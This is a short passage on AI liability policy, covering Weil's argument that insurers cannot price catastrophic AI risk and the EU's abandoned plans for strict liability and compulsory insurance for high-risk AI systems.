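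Weil would not rely on insurers for the worst risks. An insurer that would be bankrupted by a catastrophe has no more at stake than a paid auditor, so its premiums will barely reflect the risk of a catastrophe. He would require insurers to disclose their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and keep public oversight of risks that premiums don't reflect. He also expects precautions against smaller losses to help prevent larger ones, and cites the Hugging Face break-in, which involved the kind of containment failures that could lead to something much worse.

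SB 53 and the RAISE Act contain no insurance requirement. In October 2020, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to propose strict liability and compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk AI systems. Parliament's draft limited compensation to €2 million for deaths and injuries and €1 million for property damage and some financial losses. The Commission left out both strict liability and compulsory insurance when it proposed the AI Liability Directive two years later, and it later withdrew the proposal.
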